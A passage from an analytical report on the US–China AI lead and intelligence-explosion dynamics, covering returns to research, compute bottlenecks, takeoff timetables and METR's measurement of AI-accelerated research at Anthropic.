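Percentage gaps can also mislead because they don't measure time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3% behind its American rivals, down from 15% earlier in the year. On the LiveBench benchmark, the scores were 81.1 and 83.4. Without knowing how long American models took to go from 81.1 to 83.4, we can't tell whether the lead was two weeks or six months.

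Private and government tests suggest that China was about six to ten months behind in 2026, but they don't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, while Epoch's general figure rose from three months to four. On November 27, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and suggested that restrictions on chips and copying might extend the lag to nine months.

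Whether a lead is six months or ten matters to anyone who wants to slow the race. Dario Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

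All these comparisons use models that companies have released or let outsiders test. A company may have had a better one for months. If two projects reach the same level at different times and each waits before releasing its model, the real lead is

real lead = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the follower's public models are seven months behind the leader's. If the leader holds its models back for four months before release and the follower for one, the real lead is ten months. The measured lag is correct if both wait equally long, and it overstates the real lead if the follower waits longer.

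Epoch expects the first of these errors to be the usual one in its comparison of open and closed models, because leading closed companies don't always release their best work. For example, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, partner organizations were already using it to find and fix software flaws, before the public could use it. AISI counts Mythos Preview as one of two models responsible for some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Yet Anthropic's place in the table of companies above is based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was on general sale.

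Private use of such a model can have large effects. In June, 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests that Mythos contributed, but the count doesn't separate the flaws it found from those found by other means.

A delay in releasing a model also matters more if the company uses the model for research in the meantime. CFR suggests that the American lead over China may be growing because American companies now use AI to speed up work on their next models. Public scores would show this speedup only when the next models came out. A leader near the crossover would have even more reason to keep its best system private, so public measurements would probably be least reliable at the stage in Bostrom's example.

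### Copying and theft

The fission bomb in Bostrom's table is the best historical case of theft shortening a lag. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, and several other spies gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed its design. The Soviet Union still lagged by 49 months because it had to produce the plutonium itself. Historians often estimate that the spying saved a year or two, so without it the lag might have been five or six years.

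AI developers can copy other models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford did this openly with Alpaca, a small model they trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600, and in the researchers' own small comparison, people liked the two models' answers about equally. Rivals have reportedly done the same in secret and on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

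These numbers show the scale of the alleged copying more clearly than its effect. The accused companies also do their own research, and nobody outside them can tell how far behind they would be without Claude's answers. Anthropic added more defenses in October. If the Chinese lag grows over the next year, that will be some evidence that distillation had been shortening it, although tighter chip controls could also increase the lag.

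Copying answers may also transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be one reason Kimi K3 did poorly in cyberattacks. Perhaps the safeguards on American companies' public models block many requests for help with cyberattacks, leaving a rival with few good examples to learn from. The government testers switched those safeguards off to measure what the American models could do. If this explanation is right, a leader can protect its lead in a particular skill by refusing to sell it, even while rivals catch up in everything else.

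Chinese companies also have fewer chips and people to close the remaining gap themselves. Qian notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Researchers at Chinese companies are short of computing power for experiments. These companies therefore resemble the follower in Gan's model, which keeps pace by learning from the leader but would take a long time to catch up alone.

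### First place in autumn 2026

Leads at the top have become much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place changed hands 17 times between early 2024 and July 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

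The lead kept changing in the autumn, passing from one company to another twice in three weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 was first on Artificial Analysis's index on October 27. The next day, Artificial Analysis posted that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, although only selected users had access to it. By November 17, Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2. Changes over a longer period are harder to count because the index kept changing. On September 4, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had nearly mastered and gave more weight to private questions. Such revisions could alter the order even without a new model.

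Frequent changes in first place also reflect when companies release their models. Suppose two companies improve at the same steady pace, with one a month behind the other. Each releases its latest model every three months, and the weaker company does so six weeks after the stronger one. Every release then takes first place, because six weeks of progress more than makes up for being a month behind. The lead in the rankings changes every six weeks, although the same company is ahead the whole time.

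Even so, the weaker company could do this only if it was less than six weeks behind. So the turnover is good evidence that several companies are close together, unless one is holding back something much better.

It is much weaker evidence that the companies would stay close in capability after the crossover. Epoch's scores have risen along a straight line since late 2024, so a lead of a given length has meant about the same gap in points. If capability began to double every month, a seven-week lead would make the leader about three times as capable as its rival. That is more than either company could gain by releasing its next model a few weeks early.

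## Whether AI research done by AI would keep speeding up

To get the hyperbolic growth in Box 4, Bostrom assumes that software gets easier to improve as it gets better. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to replace that assumption with estimates. They mostly ask whether AI research done by AI would keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, which would be a software intelligence explosion. Better software supplies more research labor, but each improvement takes more research than the last. The outcome depends on whether the labor or the research needed per improvement grows faster.

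### Returns to research effort

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a toy model in which AI systems improve their own software by writing papers. The model starts with one system, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes six papers, which two systems write in three months. The third takes 18, which four systems write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Suppose instead that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second then takes three papers and a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. Each doubling lasts three quarters as long as the last,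 so the formula gives an infinite workforce after eight months.

The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. They are about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if *r* is above one and longer if it is below one. If *r* is exactly one, growth is exponential.

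Forethought starts its calculation when AI can do all AI research, some way past the crossover, and assumes the first doubling then takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days. Even with this slowdown, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

The next table applies the formula to two projects on identical paths, six months apart. Months count from when AI takes over the leader's research. The ratios follow from Forethought's definition, though Forethought does not give them.

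| Returns | Length of each doubling | Leader's advantage at month 6 | Leader's advantage at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice the last | 7 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 | The same | 64 times | 64 times |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 590 times | Formula reaches infinity in month 10 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | Formula reaches infinity in month 3 | |

The advantage here is in software efficiency, which is roughly how many AI researchers of a given quality the same chips could run. At month 6, when the follower has just automated its own research, a leader with returns of 0.7 is 14 times ahead, although its progress has been slowing for six months. A six-month lead could therefore give a large advantage for a while, even without an explosion.

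### What past progress suggests

The returns can be estimated before AI does the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought gives a simple example from algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of people trained or employed in computing grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 4.

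For fields closer to AI, Forethought uses estimates by Epoch AI, which measures effort by the number of researchers in each field. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning games from less data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these, but the estimate for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

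Forethought then adjusts the figures because they mostly leave out gains from fine-tuning and from giving models better tools, which might double the returns. They also leave out new abilities, which might double the returns again. Forethought's best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But researchers made all this progress while their supply of chips was growing, and some of it may have depended on the extra chips. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

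That range covers very different races. At 0.5, the leader would be seven times as far along as the follower at month 6, but less than twice as far along by month 12. At 2, the leader's curve would reach infinity in the fourth month, before the follower had automated its research. The adjustments are judgments, not measurements, and they are large compared with the distance from the threshold. Returns must eventually fall to zero because there is a limit to what a given chip can do, but Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit just above human level.

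In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to today's AI companies. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. They put the returns to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if those seven points tripled research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

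The observed figure is lower, at 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points in a little over a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it was getting stronger. Because the 9% is an average, it could hide a large increase, such as a rise from 3% a point at the start to 15% at the end. As long as the loop stays below the threshold, the value of a six-month lead depends on the growth in chips and staff, and AI's own research does not keep widening the ratio.

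### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that people who expect AI to race far beyond human intelligence have not justified their assumptions about growth. He holds that the prediction of a long period of exponential or hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. The economic record supports this, since steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

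*Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, answers Thorstad and other critics with philosophical and empirical arguments. As returns are defined here, research can keep speeding up even as ideas get harder to find. In the faster version of the toy model, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last and still arrives sooner. Computer hardware has shown high returns in practice despite rising difficulty. Chip research has needed ever more money, but according to Forethought, the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending, or about five times for graphics chips since 2006. Thorstad's objection succeeds only if difficulty rises faster than the supply of AI researchers.

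His demand for strong evidence is harder to meet, because estimates of the returns fall on both sides of one. AI researchers may also be less useful than their number suggests. A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* points out that a second copy of an AI system doesn't bring different training and ideas, as a second person would. If twice as many copies did only 1.5 times as much useful research, returns of 1.4 would fall to about 0.8.

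But Thorstad is arguing against the claim that growth will continue long enough to leave human intelligence orders of magnitude behind. A six-month lead can matter with much less growth than that. If returns were 0.7, he would be right that there is no explosion, but the leader would still have its temporary 14-fold advantage.

AI researchers were already divided before most of these estimates appeared. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked some of its 2,778 respondents about the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. The survey's combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, so many respondents were judging something they considered decades away. In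 a smaller study by the evaluator METR in August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%.

### Whether experiments would run short of chips

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training takes chips. A million automated researchers could think of more experiments than a thousand people could, but they would not have enough chips to run them all. If progress is limited by how many experiments can be run, the extra researchers would add little.

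Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, plenty of labor can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below one, the shortage puts a ceiling on output, however much labor there is. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula for the speed of progress:

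speed = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *K* is the supply of chips, *L* is research labor, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − *ρ*). If *K* stays at 1 and *ρ* is negative, software progress can never exceed 2^(−1/*ρ*) times its present speed. Critics of the explosion hypothesis often take *ρ* from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed.

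The last column below shows the largest advantage a six-month lead could give under each ceiling. It assumes that software efficiency now doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, and that the leader spends the whole six months at top speed.

| *ρ* | Elasticity | Maximum speed | Largest advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 times | 50 times |
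| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | More than 4 billion times |

The last figure is unrealistic, because rising difficulty or physical limits would slow the leader long before then. It means only that a ceiling so high would not hold the leader back. A strong bottleneck, by contrast, would limit the advantage to a few times or a few dozen times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They gathered data on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-years. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. From the size of that response, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers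 can easily replace chips.

They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that a useful experiment has to grow in proportion to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

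Under the first estimate, the answer again depends on whether the returns to research exceed one. Under the second, an explosion would require software to become easier to improve as it advanced, by so much that human researchers alone could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power on experiments as on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time. The high estimate is also more fragile than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculate chip prices in another way,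 it drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which puts it below the threshold.

Forethought's best reply to the objection is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so neither input holds the other back. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Forethought points out that the world can run fewer of those than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but a milder one could have been present all along, partly offset by growing research teams.

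Forethought also doubts that manufacturing is a useful guide. Factory studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labor many thousands of times. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

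Forethought estimates *ρ* at between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year. Aschenbrenner forecasts a gain of at least that size. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less optimistic about the returns. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and labor for one third, doubling the labor alone raises total effort by only 26%. The effective returns then fall by about two thirds, to below one. They call for experiments that randomly assign research teams different computing budgets.

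If chips do limit research, a race depends less on who is six months ahead and more on who has more chips. A follower with twice the leader's supply could run twice as many experiments and might catch up, even if both had as many automated researchers as they could use.

### Capability and efficiency

Most of these models treat research labor as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers this implausible for AI research and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much work a given number of chips can do on the tasks AI can do. The numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

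An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve fast enough in both its efficiency and the range of research tasks it can do. If AI could do only half the tasks, people would still have to do the rest, however efficient AI became. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, unlimited AI labor would then raise research capacity only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. But if AI took on more tasks without becoming more efficient, it would spread the same amount of labor more thinly, and total research could never exceed what the existing people and chips supply between them.

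Tadepalli turns each requirement into a rate of return, which must be above one:

efficiency returns = *g*ₑ / *g*ᵣ

capability returns = *k* × *s* × *g*ₕ / ((1 − *σ*) × *g*ᵣ)

The rates are annual and logarithmic. Efficiency grows at *g*ₑ = 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at *g*ᵣ = 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

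Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so *g*ₕ is 1.93. About 46% of that growth came from software (*s*), and the rest came from more computing power. *k* describes how research work divides between short and long tasks. Its value of 1.31 implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The elasticity between tasks, *σ*, is 0.61. Together these values give capability returns of 3.45.

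All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence.

| Which kind of progress is fast enough | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, giving an explosion | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli does not treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, whereas knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurs in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth.

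Measurements of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten. The highest, 1.17, comes from the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science test, and would put efficiency returns at about 1.4. The lowest, 0.09, would put them at about 0.1, and counts only improvements that help models of every size. Those improvements made training 2.6 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The total gain was almost 7,000-fold, and the rest of it came from changes that help more as models get larger. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop adding anything until developers have more computing power. If much of past progress was like this, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would be far less likely than Tadepalli's central figures imply.

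The early advantage from a six-month lead depends less on whether returns are above or below one than on how fast progress is when AI takes over. In the simulations, the median of the lower return is 0.99, compared with 1.07 in the central case. In the calculation used for the first table, returns of 1.07 make the leader about 110 times as efficient as the follower at month 6, and returns of 0.99 make it 60 times as efficient. The two results differ much more by month 12, when they are about 970 and 50 times. If the first doubling took two months instead of one, returns of exactly one would give the leader an 8-fold advantage instead of a 64-fold one.

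Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which probably makes an intelligence explosion look too easy. But in the model, AI never automates research completely, and an AI system with better judgment than any human counts only as a more efficient system. Both assumptions could make an explosion look too hard.

### Delays in the loop

Ord showed that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date if the cycle of designing, training and testing a new system has a minimum length. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how much the length of the cycle limits acceleration. He uses a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

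*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and *σ* (not the elasticity above) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is greater than one, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. More money or chips can speed up progress without changing *R*, so fast progress does not prove that AI is amplifying its own improvement. *R* can also pass one some time before anyone notices an acceleration.

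Because of the delay, a small advantage can grow by a factor of at most *R* per cycle, however much research a project does. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so if *R* is 2 and a cycle takes six months, a leader that is 10% ahead could be at most about 21% ahead six months later. If a cycle took one month, the advantage could double on that scale up to six times in the same period, enough to make a small advantage very large.

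Forethought expects training cycles to get shorter. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month training run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. Repeating this would keep shortening the cycle, but only while software kept improving by large factors. A company in a race might also prefer to use the whole gain to make its next system more powerful.

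Burtsev also simulates how long AI would take to go from general human level to superintelligence, using four strengths of feedback and a half-year delay. It takes 72 years without feedback, and 53 years, 12 years, 2.7 years and a little over five months as the feedback gets stronger. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the feedback and Burtsev based the underlying pace on surveys that put human-level AI around 2050. Only with the strongest feedback would a project with a six-month lead reach superintelligence before its rival reached human level. In the 2.7-year case, both projects would be between the two levels at the same time for more than two years.

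In all the simulations where *R* rises above one, it later falls back below one, because progress gets harder as the system nears the limits of the current approach. Cunningham and colleagues write that acceleration could also stop if AI is much better at improving some parts of a system than others. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, training would become only twice as efficient. A leader that got there first would be at most twice as efficient as its rival, and the rival would make the same gain six months later.

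Acceleration might also depend on several projects learning from one another. Suppose each of two companies has an *R* of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but Burtsev's formula gives the pair a combined *R* of 1.1. In his simulation, the transition to superintelligence takes 2.8 years in an open network like this and 6.1 years when laboratories are more secretive. If the leading company stopped sharing to protect its lead, the combined *R* would fall to 0.7, and even the leader could no longer sustain its acceleration.

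## How long each stage would take

Burtsev's simulations show that even research that speeds itself up could take anywhere from months to decades to reach superintelligence. Bostrom simply assumed nine months from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. Since 2023, several forecasters have published timetables and explained their reasoning, though they divide the stages at different points.

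### Timetables since 2023

In Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast, AI takes about three years to go from 20% of human jobs to all of them. Davidson estimated that training an AI for every job would take roughly 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training one for a fifth of them, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. He then estimated how fast companies could add chips and improve algorithms, with AI doing more and more of the research. To increase 10,000-fold in three years, effective computing power has to grow about 20-fold a year. Davidson made this estimate when GPT-4 was new, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

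*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, has a much faster timeline. A superhuman coder appears in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. The forecasters treat these dates as very uncertain, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai 2027 what superintelligence looks like linkpost*. They estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then divided that time by a multiplier for AI's help. The multiplier rises from 5 for the superhuman coder to 25 for the superhuman researcher and 250 by November. One month produces about two years of unaided progress at a multiplier of 25, and almost 21 years at 250.

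These multipliers apply only to algorithms, and progress also depends on chips. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, responds in a blog post quoted on the wiki page *ai 2027* that algorithms have supplied about half of AI's progress since 2020. If they improved ten times as fast while the supply of chips stayed fixed, overall progress would still be about five times as fast.

In *AI 2027*, the leading company starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Chinese spies steal one of its models in February 2027, and by autumn the main Chinese project is only two months behind.

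The same group, AI Futures Project, used a slower timetable in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* supposes that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from the Automated Coder, which fully automates software engineering, to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group offers the 18 months only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff.

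It explains its figures on China more fully. It puts the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The reason it gives is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan's model of a follower that learns from the leader starts from similar numbers.

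| Timetable | From | To | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human baseline | Crossover | 9 months |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Crossover | Strong superintelligence | 3 months |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of jobs | AI can do all jobs | About 3 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do all jobs | Significantly superhuman AI | Up to 1 year |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 5 months |
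| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence | 4 months |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 18 months |

None of the later timetables starts where Bostrom's does. His human baseline is an ordinary adult's general ability, but AI systems have become superhuman at some tasks while still failing at others that most people find easy, so it is hard to say when the takeoff begins. This matters little for the race because the first stage cancels out of the leader's margin, which is *L* − *b*, the time lead minus the final stretch.

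The end points matter more. Strong superintelligence far exceeds all of present humanity combined, but Top-Expert-Dominating AI only has to beat the best person in each field, so a timetable that ends with the latter leaves out part of Bostrom's final stretch. None of the later timetables includes the crossover either, so anyone applying the rule has to choose another milestone as a substitute. The next table shows the results for several. Davidson doesn't specify a lead, so his row uses Bostrom's six months.

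| Timetable | Milestone used as the crossover | Lead (*L*) | Final stretch (*b*) | Margin (*L* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Crossover | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Davidson | AI can do all jobs | 6 months | 12 months | Minus 6 months |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman AI researcher | 3 to 9 months | 4 months | Minus 1 to 5 months |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | 3 to 9 months | 9 months | Minus 6 to 0 months |
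| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 4 to 8 months | At least 18 months | Minus 10 months at best |

*AI 2027* comes closest to Bostrom's example. A leader six months ahead would finish two months before its rival's crossover if the crossover comes with the superhuman researcher, but three months after it if the crossover comes with the superhuman coder. The choice of milestone changes the margin by five months, nearly as much as the whole lead. In the 18-month timetable, a leader eight months ahead could finish before its rival's crossover only if the crossover came at least ten months after the Automated Coder.

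### How the forecasts changed during 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

The dates then moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, was doubling faster than he had assumed. He had also cut the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

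That second change shows a weakness in the method, since nobody knows what time horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways of setting the threshold, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and one on AI companies' revenue. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) made the broader criticism that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative, and that changing just one of the 33 could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

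The largest revision came on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their main reason was a new METR report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. The new measurement also weakened one of the main reasons for the later dates in the December 2025 model, which had predicted little speedup at this stage.

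Lifland and colleagues checked the new forecast in several ways. Extending the growth in engineers' self-reported productivity gives a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. The median was February 2027 in the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. A toy model by Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away, if software progress alone can sustain an explosion. These methods share much of the same evidence, so their rough agreement supports the forecast less than agreement between independent methods would. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that progress could be very fast but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

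The time between milestones matters more to a race than their dates. In the November forecast, the superhuman researcher is likely to arrive in 2027, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI has about an even chance of arriving by the end of that year. This implies that the two would arrive within months of each other, which is close to the pace of *AI 2027*. The 18-month example is consistent with this because it starts earlier, with the Automated Coder.

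### What would count as the crossover

Locating the crossover would require separating AI's contribution to its own improvement from everyone else's. This is hard when people and AI systems work on the same tasks, because most of the work can depend on both. Suppose an engineer with an AI assistant does in one week what used to take her three. Her output would fall by two thirds without the assistant, and almost all of it would disappear without her, since she decides what to build and checks the result. Measured this way, their contributions add up to more than 100%.

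One possible test is to imagine taking the AI away. If AI makes progress *m* times as fast, losing it would cost a share of progress equal to

1 − 1/*m*

This exceeds one half once *m* is above two. The opposite test is whether AI could keep up at least half of the pace without people. A project could pass the first test years before the second, because a very good assistant can double the speed of research without being able to do the research alone.

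The superhuman AI researcher is defined by a third kind of comparison, between AI alone and people alone. Lifland and colleagues place it roughly at the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Of the published milestones, this seems the closest to Bostrom's crossover, but it is still easier to reach because it leaves out the rest of the world, including rival laboratories that publish their findings and the companies that design and make chips.

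Chips alone could delay the crossover. If software accounts for about 46% of progress, as in Tadepalli's figures for time horizons, an AI that did all the software research at the old pace would supply slightly less than half of the total. It would have to do that research about 17% faster to pass one half. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms' share at perhaps 60–80%, in which case automating all of that work would be enough without any speedup.

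Choosing a different test for the crossover could easily shift its date by a year. If the crossover is the point at which losing AI would halve the pace of progress, it may be very near or already past, and the final stretch would be long. If it is the point at which AI outdoes everyone else without human help, it comes later and the final stretch is shorter, which favors the leader.

### Measurements from late 2026

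METR's report on Anthropic gives the best evidence on the first test. Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

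If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer, losing it would slow Anthropic by about 41%. Applying the 80% share to the ends of METR's range, on a logarithmic scale, gives losses of about 19% and 58%, so Anthropic could be well short of the halfway mark or already past it. By the second test, Anthropic is much further away. METR learned that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as reporting "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon." Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

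Individual productivity is a poor guide to either test. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company was moving only about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and exaggeration probably explains some of the difference. But some gap would exist even if the answers were accurate. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs experiments, and overall progress also needs more chips and data.

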